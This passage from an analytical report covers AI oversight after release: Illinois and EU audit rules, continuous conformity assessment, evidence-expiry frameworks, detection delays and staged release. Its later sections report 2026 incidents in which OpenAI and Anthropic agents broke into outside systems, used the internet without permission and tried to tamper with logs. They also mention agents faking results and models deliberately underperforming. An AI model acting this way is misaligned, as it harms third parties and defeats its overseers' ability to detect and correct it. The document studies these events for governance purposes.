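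The requirement applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). From 2028, each must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with the Act and assess its internal controls (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer (Carahsoft, *IL AI Safety Measures Act*), and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. The framework must also address risks from the developer's own use of its models (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), some of which may occur before the public can use them.

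The table compares the main duties in the European Union and Illinois.

| Duty | Who looks | At what | How often | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, conformity assessment | Provider, sometimes with an outside body | Compliance before use | Before release and after substantial modification | No lawful release without it |
| AI Act, Article 72 | Provider | Performance and continuing compliance | Throughout the system's life | Provider corrects faults; authorities can order withdrawal |
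| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider, then an authority | Serious incidents | Within 2 to 15 days | As for Article 72 |
| Illinois, annual audit | Independent auditor | Compliance with the Act and internal controls | Every year from 2028 | Fines |
| Illinois, incident reports | Developer, then state officials | Critical safety incidents | Within 72 hours, or 24 if death or serious injury is imminent | Fines |

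The Illinois audit checks whether a developer has followed its framework, but does not measure how often the developer's models cause harm. The framework concerns catastrophic risks, so it would probably not cover a fault like the sycophancy of one version of GPT-4o. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the Act, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the first fine would be at most 0.2 per cent of that revenue, and the damage to its reputation from a bad published audit might matter more.

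Neither system of rules does much to protect the retailer's customers, who are protected mainly by consumer law and by the retailer's decision to check its assistant.

### The case for independent certification

Papakonstantinou and colleagues want certificates to cover what these rules leave out. They use "responsible AI" for a company's internal processes, such as ethics reviews and risk assessments, and "trustworthy AI" for real-world results, which outsiders must be able to verify. They argue that car buyers rely on established standards and tests for safety rather than the dealer's word, and that people keep recording incidents until the car model is retired.

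They blame the lack of trust on three failures that reinforce one another. Buyers can't distinguish trustworthy systems from imitations, evaluators test models instead of the results of using them, and most measurement is about avoiding harm. In a survey they cite of 56 venture-capital practitioners, 73 per cent agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 27 per cent felt they had the in-house expertise to judge such matters. Without a recognised way to show that a system exceeds the legal minimum, companies have little reason to go beyond it.

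Papakonstantinou and colleagues consider two alternatives, internal safety teams and voluntary disclosure, inadequate. Companies can close internal teams when priorities change, as Meta did with its Responsible AI team and Microsoft with its Ethics & Society division. Voluntary disclosure can put honest companies at a disadvantage to those that publish little, because documenting a system's weaknesses gives useful material to competitors and to people who might sue. The researchers present certification as an addition to regulation and internal governance.

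They also want certificates in high-stakes fields to require evidence of benefit. A certificate for a tutoring system would require evidence that pupils learned more, as well as evidence that the system gave them no dangerous advice. This seems fair, but nobody can observe a new system's benefits before people use it. A certifier would have to issue a provisional certificate first or make the developer wait for enough evidence from a trial. The case rests mainly on analogies with other industries and on what investors believe, and it doesn't establish that certified AI products would sell for more or cause less harm.

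### Assessment in repeated cycles

In January 2026, ETSI, one of the European Union's three recognised standards organisations, published a method for keeping assessments up to date, called *continuous auditing-based conformity assessment*, or CABCA (TS 104 008; ETSI, 2026). It is intended to support the AI Act's monitoring duties, and companies can use it voluntarily.

Help Net Security's *Audits for AI systems that keep changing* describes the procedure. A company first collects the requirements that laws, standards, contracts and internal policies place on its system. It then turns each one into risks, metrics and thresholds that software can check. For the refund assistant, a requirement to follow consumer law might become a limit of 1 per cent on wrongful refusals, and a requirement to protect privacy might become a limit on how many replies reveal another customer's address.

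An assessment begins on a schedule or after an event, such as an update to the model or an unusual result. Software collects logs, test results and samples of data, compares them with the thresholds and reports whether the system still conforms. If staff fix a fault, the next assessment checks whether the fix worked. The company keeps each report and names the people responsible for dealing with each risk.

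The company may review the monitoring results itself or give an outside auditor direct access to them. A certification body can also use the results to keep a certificate current. *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, describes an arrangement in which outside auditors assess the data and an authority then decides whether to issue or revoke the certificate.

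Fraunhofer FOKUS states that ordinary audits usually take place every six to twelve months. With annual audits, the average time between a fault appearing at random and the next audit is six months. Daily assessments would reduce that to half a day if the evidence were available. But the retailer would still need about 240 days to detect a doubling of its violation rate, because it has too few labelled outcomes. Frequent assessment helps most with things that software can check directly, such as whether the payment server enforces its refund limit.

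A good system that is assessed repeatedly can also fail by chance and be suspended. A certificate that depends on repeated assessment therefore needs an alarm rule designed for repeated testing, such as the auditor's bet against the baseline. Otherwise, the certification body will soon start ignoring alarms because of the false ones.

The hardest part of monitoring is choosing the metrics. If OpenAI had run its existing release tests every hour in April 2025, the sycophantic version of GPT-4o would have kept passing. Companies also tend to choose metrics they already have data for. Participants in the NIST workshops called this the *streetlight effect*, after the person who searches for lost keys under a lamp because the light is better there. Someone still needs to read a random sample of conversations without a list of faults to look for, then add any new kinds of fault they find to the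 metrics.

### Authorisations with an expiry date

Monitoring can show that a system has changed without anyone deciding whether people should keep using it. *Operational AI Deployment Assurance* (Alsayed, 2026) distinguishes monitoring, which observes a system, from what Alsayed calls assurance, which determines whether its use is still acceptable. He proposes defined states for restricting a system, referring it to someone more senior or reassessing it after a repair.

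*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) would give that decision legal force through a digital licence for a particular use in a particular jurisdiction. The system would receive scores from 0 to 100 for risk, alignment, effects on third parties, human control and auditability. Under the default rule for high-risk uses, every score must reach its threshold. If each threshold were 60, a system scoring 90, 85, 80, 40 and 95 would be denied a licence because of its 40 for human control, even though its average is 78.

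The rule needs clearer definitions. Saparning defines the risk score as the expected probability and severity of harm, yet requires it to be *at least* the threshold. That makes sense only if a higher score means less risk. The score for harm to third parties has the same problem.

Each licence would carry an expiry date and could be suspended or revoked after a serious incident or a change in the system. It would also contain a *cryptographic hash* of the evidence, a short digital fingerprint that would no longer match if anyone altered the file. A hospital or insurer could then check that it had the same evidence as the regulator. But a matching hash wouldn't show that the evidence was sound, because the results of a biased test can be hashed like any other file.

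Srivastava explains in more detail when a conclusion should lapse. The R-BED framework attaches an expiry date and a list of dependencies to each piece of evidence. Each record identifies the exact model, prompts, tools, permissions and other components behind the evidence, and specifies how much the evidence depends on each one. A default table then sets the effect of a change, and an organisation can make the table stricter.

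| Dependence on the component | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

"Review" means a person confirms whether the evidence still applies. "Retest" means nobody may use the evidence for a new decision until someone has repeated the test. Until a set deadline, though, the evidence can still support the existing authorisation. If evidence becomes invalid, the claim it supported becomes "unresolved", which Srivastava does not treat as safe. The person responsible must then review the authorisation, which cannot expire later than the evidence it depends on.

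Compared with repeating every test after every change, this could save the retailer a great deal of work.

The framework could also miss a harmful change because it counts only declared dependencies. Few people would have listed the way Anthropic spread traffic across its servers before that caused trouble in 2025. Srivastava treats an undeclared dependency as a defect in the record, but nobody can correct a defect before noticing it. Engineers might also class a harmful change as a patch because it looks routine. The framework doesn't model how small changes accumulate, a problem that also worried participants in the MHRA's workshop on change plans. Srivastava advises organisations to set their own limit on the total. A change in the customers would go unnoticed unless someone compared the conditions in use with those recorded for the test.

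Under R-BED, an organisation can take credit for a safeguard only if it has evidence that the safeguard works. In a hypothetical example, 12 of 40 failures cause harm without a safeguard, compared with 1 of 80 with it. From these raw figures, the safeguard appears to prevent 96 per cent of the harm. Srivastava instead divides the highest plausible rate with the safeguard by the lowest plausible rate without it, which gives a ratio of 0.41 and a more cautious estimate of a 59 per cent reduction. Human review has to pass a similar test, in which someone plants errors among the cases and measures how many the reviewers catch at a realistic workload.

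Srivastava's and Saparning's schemes are still proposals. Srivastava's main example is a synthetic refund agent, and he lists seven hypotheses that others would need to test. Saparning's licence has no legal force. ETSI's specification is available to companies now, and the Illinois audit is law but won't begin until 2028.

### Who pays for the monitoring

A company that monitors itself may lose money by finding its mistakes. Suppose the assistant wrongly refuses 250 refunds of 60 euros each month, and one affected customer in five complains successfully. Without monitoring, the retailer pays back 50 refunds, or 3,000 euros. If it finds and corrects all 250 cases, it pays 15,000 euros, plus the wages of the people who checked. Finding wrongful payments would save it money, so a retailer that followed its financial interest would monitor those much more carefully than wrongful refusals.

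A penalty could change this. If an outside auditor had a one in ten chance of discovering the 200 uncorrected refusals, honest monitoring would be cheaper only if the fine and repayments together exceeded 120,000 euros, even if the checkers were unpaid. The retailer might also monitor the assistant to protect its reputation and keep its customers, but these motives are weaker when customers don't know they were wrongly refused.

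An outside auditor has less incentive to overlook faults, but still has some. Srivastava grades the independence of evidence from I0, for a team that assesses its own work, to I3, for an outside party with no commercial dependence on the result. The Illinois auditor may own no stake in the developer, but the developer hires the auditor each year. An auditor who hopes to be hired again would not clearly qualify as I3. If a regulator chose the auditor, and all developers paid into a common fund, the auditor would be less likely to lose future work over a severe report.

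Insurers are another possible monitor. They normally set prices from past losses, but they have few records of losses from AI. A commentary on Mondaq, which republishes articles by law firms, suggests that continuous monitoring could partly fill the gap. An insurer might ask for error rates, records of human intervention and the ability to return to an earlier version. It could then impose a higher excess on a company without monitoring, limit its cover or refuse to insure it. The commentary predicts that the better insurers will learn to judge the quality of a company's monitoring instead of only asking whether it has any.

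An insurer has a financial reason to look for faults, but only those that could lead to claims it must pay. If customers never dispute wrongful refusals, the insurer loses nothing and has no financial reason to find them. The logs may also be used against the company that keeps them. The commentary predicts disputes over gaps in logging, slow responses to alerts and faults that were visible in the data before a claim. A company might respond by monitoring more carefully or by recording less. The commentary presents most of this as a forecast, so monitoring by insurers is best seen as a developing practice.

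### The power to stop a system

Revoking a certificate changes nothing unless someone acts on the revocation. Similarly, publishing the weaknesses of Epic's first sepsis model did not stop organisations from using it. Saparning proposes a machine-readable licence that hospitals, ports and insurers can check automatically. For example, a payment company could reject any refund order from an assistant whose licence had lapsed, while the assistant could still talk to customers.

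That arrangement gives the payment company a lot of power, and a false alarm could stop thousands of correct refunds. R-BED lets the person in charge respond without a full stop, by restricting the system, passing the decision to a higher authority or requiring a repair before any expansion. A restriction must prevent the harm. If the assistant is revealing customers' addresses, serving only a tenth of the customers would reduce the number of victims but leave the cause in place. Blocking its access to addresses would be adequate if the block worked outside the model and someone had tested it.

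The retailer can stop its assistant quickly only if it has kept another way to handle refunds. If it has dismissed the staff who handled them before, switching off the assistant would leave customers without an answer, and managers might delay a shutdown they would otherwise order at once. A certifier could therefore require the retailer to rehearse a shutdown, just as it requires accuracy tests.

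Control also depends on where the model runs. A supplier that hosts a model can withdraw it from every customer, though doing so may harm customers whose own tests show no fault. If the supplier has published the model's weights, other people can run copies on their own computers. Participants in the NIST workshops found it hard even to track what happens to such models after release. A regulator could still revoke the certificate and forbid companies to sell products based on the model, but it couldn't recall the copies.

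## Which harms does monitoring catch too late?

A monitor that counts harmful events can't raise an alarm until some have happened. That is tolerable for wrongful refunds, which are common enough to count, cost a limited sum each and can be repaid. If a single event could kill thousands of people, an alarm after the first one would come too late. This is the main reason for requiring a developer to prove a system is safe before releasing it.

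### Harm before correction

The average harm done between a change for the worse and its correction is

H = (r₁ − r₀) · V · (D + R) · S

where r₀ and r₁ are the violation rates before and after the change, V is the number of uses per day, D is the detection delay in days, R is the number of days people take to stop the harm after the alarm, and S is the average severity of a violation.

The retailer has about 3,300 conversations a day. If its violation rate rises from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent, it has about 3.3 extra violations a day. If it takes 240 days to detect the rise and a week to respond, there will be about 820 extra violations. At 60 euros each, they come to some 49,000 euros, most of which the retailer can then repay by going back through its records.

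Suppose the assistant advises people on doses of medicine, and each violation puts someone in hospital. The same figures give 820 extra admissions. Labelling more conversations would reduce that number, but the auditor's bet needs about 11,900 outcomes to detect a doubled rate. Even if staff labelled every conversation immediately, the alarm would take three and a half days, and 12 extra people would already be in hospital. If even one such event is intolerable, monitoring is too late however quickly it detects the change.

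Buhl and colleagues use a worst-case version of this product in their safety case for an AI research agent. Following work by Paul Christiano, they call a setting *low-stakes* if ρk is small compared with the total value at stake, where ρ is the most that any single decision can lose and k is the delay before the developers retrain the system. If the payment server rejects refunds above 50 euros and the retailer needs a week to correct the assistant, wrongful payments can cost it at most 50 × 23,000, or about 1.2 million euros, which a large retailer could survive. In a *high-stakes* setting, a handful of decisions can do unacceptable damage, so correcting the system quickly isn't enough.

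A developer can sometimes turn a high-stakes setting into a low-stakes one by limiting what the system can reach. In the safety case, the developer does this by running the agent in the isolated data centre, for perhaps 12 hours at a time. The argument assumes that the data centre is secure and that the agent is not *extremely* superhuman. Someone would have to establish both before the agent started work.

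### Starting with a small release

Developers often release a system to a few users first. How much harm this prevents depends on what limits the speed of detection. Suppose a service with 10 million uses a day can label every use automatically and correctly, and takes a day to restore the previous version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. The table shows what happens if the new version doubles the violation rate from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent.

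| Share released | Time to alarm | Extra violations before alarm | Extra violations during response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.7 minutes | 12 | 10,000 |
| 10% | 17 minutes | 12 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 2.9 hours | 12 | 100 |

The smaller release reduces the harm done while people respond to the alarm, but not the harm done before it, because the monitor needs the same number of outcomes and takes longer to collect them. The developer could get almost the same reduction at full release by cutting the response time from a day to 15 minutes, for example by automatically restoring the old version.

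The retailer's position is different because its staff can label only 50 conversations a day, so detection takes 240 days whether the assistant handles all customers or a tenth of them. Releasing it to a tenth of customers therefore cuts the extra violations before the alarm from 800 to 80. Staged release helps most when labels are scarce, but to get the full benefit, the retailer would have to stay at the first stage for eight months.

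A small release can be falsely reassuring about very rare harms. If a catastrophe happens once in 10 million uses, a pilot of 100,000 uses has a 99 per cent chance of ending without one. If the developer then expands to 10 million uses a day, it can expect about one catastrophe a day. A pilot also can't reveal harms that appear only at scale, such as thousands of assistants making the same mistake in a market at once.

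### The length of the delay in three incidents

Three disclosures in 2026 give some idea of how long detection and response take. In each case, AI agents gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems. The agents were in internal testing or use at OpenAI and Anthropic, without a public product's usual safeguards, so these were not strictly failures of monitoring after release. But they involved the same steps of noticing a harm, telling the people affected and stopping it.

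| Incident | Event | Developer found it | Organisation told | Public told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare statistics portal (OpenAI) | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | 23–24 July | From 27 July | 30 July |

The Medicare case concerned a website with statistics on Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out the dates in order, drawn mostly from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and another 29 to email Services Australia, the agency responsible, at an inbox for tips from the public. The agency confirmed the fault and took the website offline on 15 September, 88 days after the breach.

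About 34 of those 88 days were response time, which a better detector at OpenAI could not have shortened. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told an Australian inquiry that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He said the company had learned to inform people even when its information was incomplete.

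Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor" and that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The same delay would have mattered far more if the portal had held those records.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, found its intrusion much sooner. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the activity on its own systems when the two companies' teams made contact, so the victim was the better monitor in this case. *Anthropic AI models hacked 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, by O'Neill and Ghaffary for Bloomberg, reports that neither Anthropic nor the three organisations had noticed anything. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic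 began to look only after OpenAI's disclosure and found all three cases within two days. The delay of roughly three months or more occurred because nobody had looked earlier.

A duty to report would shorten the part of the delay that companies control. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they chose whether to disclose such incidents and would welcome compulsory reporting, according to the Czech broadcaster ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*. Australia's government has since announced that it will make reporting compulsory.

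### Near-misses and precursors

If a harm is too severe to wait for, a monitor can count a *precursor*, something that tends to come before the harm and may itself be harmless. In a *near-miss*, a safeguard or luck prevents the harm at the last moment, as when the payment server rejects an order to refund 5,000 euros.

Suppose a precursor occurs once in 1,000 uses, and one precursor in 10,000 leads to a catastrophe. The catastrophe then happens once in 10 million uses. An auditor who counts catastrophes would need about 119 million uses to detect a doubling of the rate, and about 24 catastrophes would have happened by then. If she counts precursors instead, she needs about 11,900 uses and will probably see no catastrophe.

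The saving depends on the share of precursors that lead to catastrophe staying the same. If an engineer accidentally weakens the last safeguard and that share rises from one in 10,000 to one in 100, the risk rises a hundredfold while the number of precursors doesn't change. An auditor should therefore test the safeguard separately and look for evidence that the precursor predicts this particular harm. She might check whether it predicts milder versions of the harm, which are common enough to count, or plant faults in a closed environment and see whether the precursor appears before the damage. Neither check is conclusive, since a catastrophe may have causes that its milder versions lack.

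OpenAI had warnings before the Hugging Face breach. In late May, an internal team saw agents communicating in an unintended way and using the internet without permission, according to OpenAI's August technical report. On 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that the run could continue. After a more serious problem in early July, the company paused such evaluations, then resumed them on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand how significant the agents' communication was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings the company missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI concedes that some could have triggered an earlier response.

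These signals look obvious partly because we know what followed. To judge how well such an alert predicts a breach, we would need to know how many similar alerts were not followed by one. But even a weak predictor can justify stopping a test. If stopping costs C and a breach would cost S, stopping is worthwhile when the chance of a breach exceeds C/S. For example, if stopping costs $10,000 and a breach would cost $10 million, any chance above 1 in 1,000 justifies stopping.

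METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against users' intentions, left test environments or faked results. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to track such events systematically. Like other incident reports, the list can't show how common these events are, and nobody has yet shown which of them predict worse ones. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face incident called it "a major warning shot" and suggested that it might be the last. This is one person's judgement, based on a close view of the evidence, and it may be right, but one incident can't establish how often such events lead to something worse.

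### Slow, diffuse and permanent harms

Some harms become visible only long after the exposure that causes them. If L is the time between exposure and visible harm, the delay in the formula becomes L + D + R. Suppose a companion chatbot gains a million new users a year and harms one in 1,000 of them, but only after three years. By the time the first case appears, three million people have used it, and even an immediate alarm would not help the about 3,000 of them who have been harmed or will be.

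Testing before release has the same difficulty, because a trial would have to last more than three years to reveal the harm. A developer could instead measure an early sign, such as whether users start to see less of their friends, but would need evidence that this sign leads to the later harm. The developer could also limit the number of users until the first group has used the chatbot for three years, but few companies would accept that unless the law required it.

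A *diffuse* harm is too small in each case for anyone to call it a violation. Suppose a new version of the refund assistant is slightly better at persuading customers to accept partial refunds, so the average refund is one euro lower. Every decision follows the policy, so the violation rate stays at zero, but over 100,000 refunds customers lose 100,000 euros.

The retailer can detect this with a randomised A/B test. If refunds have a standard deviation of 40 euros, it needs about 25,000 refunds in each group for an 80 per cent chance of finding the difference. Once everyone has the new version, there is no comparison group. A staged release therefore helps detect diffuse harms if the developer chooses the first users at random. Even then, the comparison fails if the harm spreads to people outside the first group. For example, a chatbot that made public debate slightly less accurate would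 affect people who never used it.

Developers can't respond quickly to a fault in an open-weight model, because nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded. If use of the faulty version halved every year, the remaining harm would equal 1.44 years of harm at the original rate (1/ln 2). A developer could first offer the model through its own servers for some months, while it can still switch the model off. But this trial would be weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because people who later download the model can retrain it and remove its safeguards. The case for proof of safety before publication is therefore particularly strong for severe misuse and much weaker for ordinary errors, which users can correct in their own copies.

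### People who did not agree to a test

When a developer releases a system partly to learn how it fails, its users bear some of the risk of an experiment. People in a medical trial are normally told the risks and can decline to take part or withdraw. The 800 customers whom the assistant wrongly refuses before the alarm goes off have usually agreed only to the shop's terms.

The retailer could deal with this fairly easily by telling customers that the assistant is new, letting them choose a human and repaying them for every mistake it finds. Letting people opt out weakens the evidence, because the customers who stay may be more patient or better at using chatbots. But keeping the old system can also harm people who had no say, for example if the retailer's human staff wrongly refuse 0.5 per cent of customers and the assistant would wrongly refuse 0.1 per cent.

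Users can't consent on behalf of other people whom a system might harm. Services Australia and Hugging Face were not taking part in OpenAI's research, and two of the three organisations in Anthropic's case learned of the intrusion only when Anthropic contacted them. A developer can't get consent from each of millions of possible victims, so before the system could reach them, someone who represents them, such as a regulator, would have to decide what risk the developer may impose.

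### Proof beforehand or liability afterwards

A developer that expects to pay for any damage has a reason to be careful even if nobody inspects its product first. This works well if the developer can afford the damage and the victims can discover who caused it. Neither condition is likely to hold for a catastrophe. Suppose a company worth 10 billion dollars has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing a trillion dollars of damage. The expected harm is a billion dollars a year. But the company can't lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is at most 10 million dollars a year, and it has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention.

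Even minor harms can go undiscovered. Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI hadn't written to the agency. For small harms, a large enough penalty could make up for the low chance of discovery, as with the retailer's undiscovered refusals. For harms greater than the company could pay for, a regulator has to act in advance.

It is less obvious what proof to ask for. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 10 million takes about 30 million tests without a failure, so counting failures won't work. A developer can try to show that a system is unable to cause the harm. Buhl and colleagues list such inability arguments among the types of safety case that researchers have sketched, along with control arguments, which rely on safeguards around the model. If skilled testers switch off a model's safeguards, give it all the help they can and still can't get it to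 carry out an essential step of an attack, the result doesn't depend on how often users would ask for such an attack. The testers may have missed a better method, though, or the model may have deliberately underperformed. A developer also can't use this argument once a model has the ability.

Supporters of monitoring can reply that testing before release did not prevent the incidents of 2026. The Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's three cases happened during such tests. OpenAI was running its evaluation without the usual safeguards to measure what its models could do, and the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that it never meant to release. A rule requiring proof only before public release would not have applied. To cover these cases, a regulator would have to require evidence that the test environment was secure before a developer put a capable model in it.

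Another part of the reply is that records are valuable. Anthropic found its three cases by reviewing 141,006 stored test sessions. If each case took up one session, a random sample of 1,000 would have had only a 2 per cent chance of including any of them, so being able to search all the stored records matters for events this rare. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a retrospective review of billions of runs. It later said it was spending more than 500,000 dollars a day to have its models examine about 50 petabytes of data.

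Records let people reconstruct an event but don't undo it, and they may be incomplete. Greenblatt (2026), one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach, reports that the agents had tried to tamper with logs. A developer should therefore store its logs where the system under test can't change them.

Outsiders also depend on the developer for access. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They state that the company's redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. But OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The warnings of May and June fell outside that period, so the public has mainly OpenAI's own account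 of the decision to let the tests continue.
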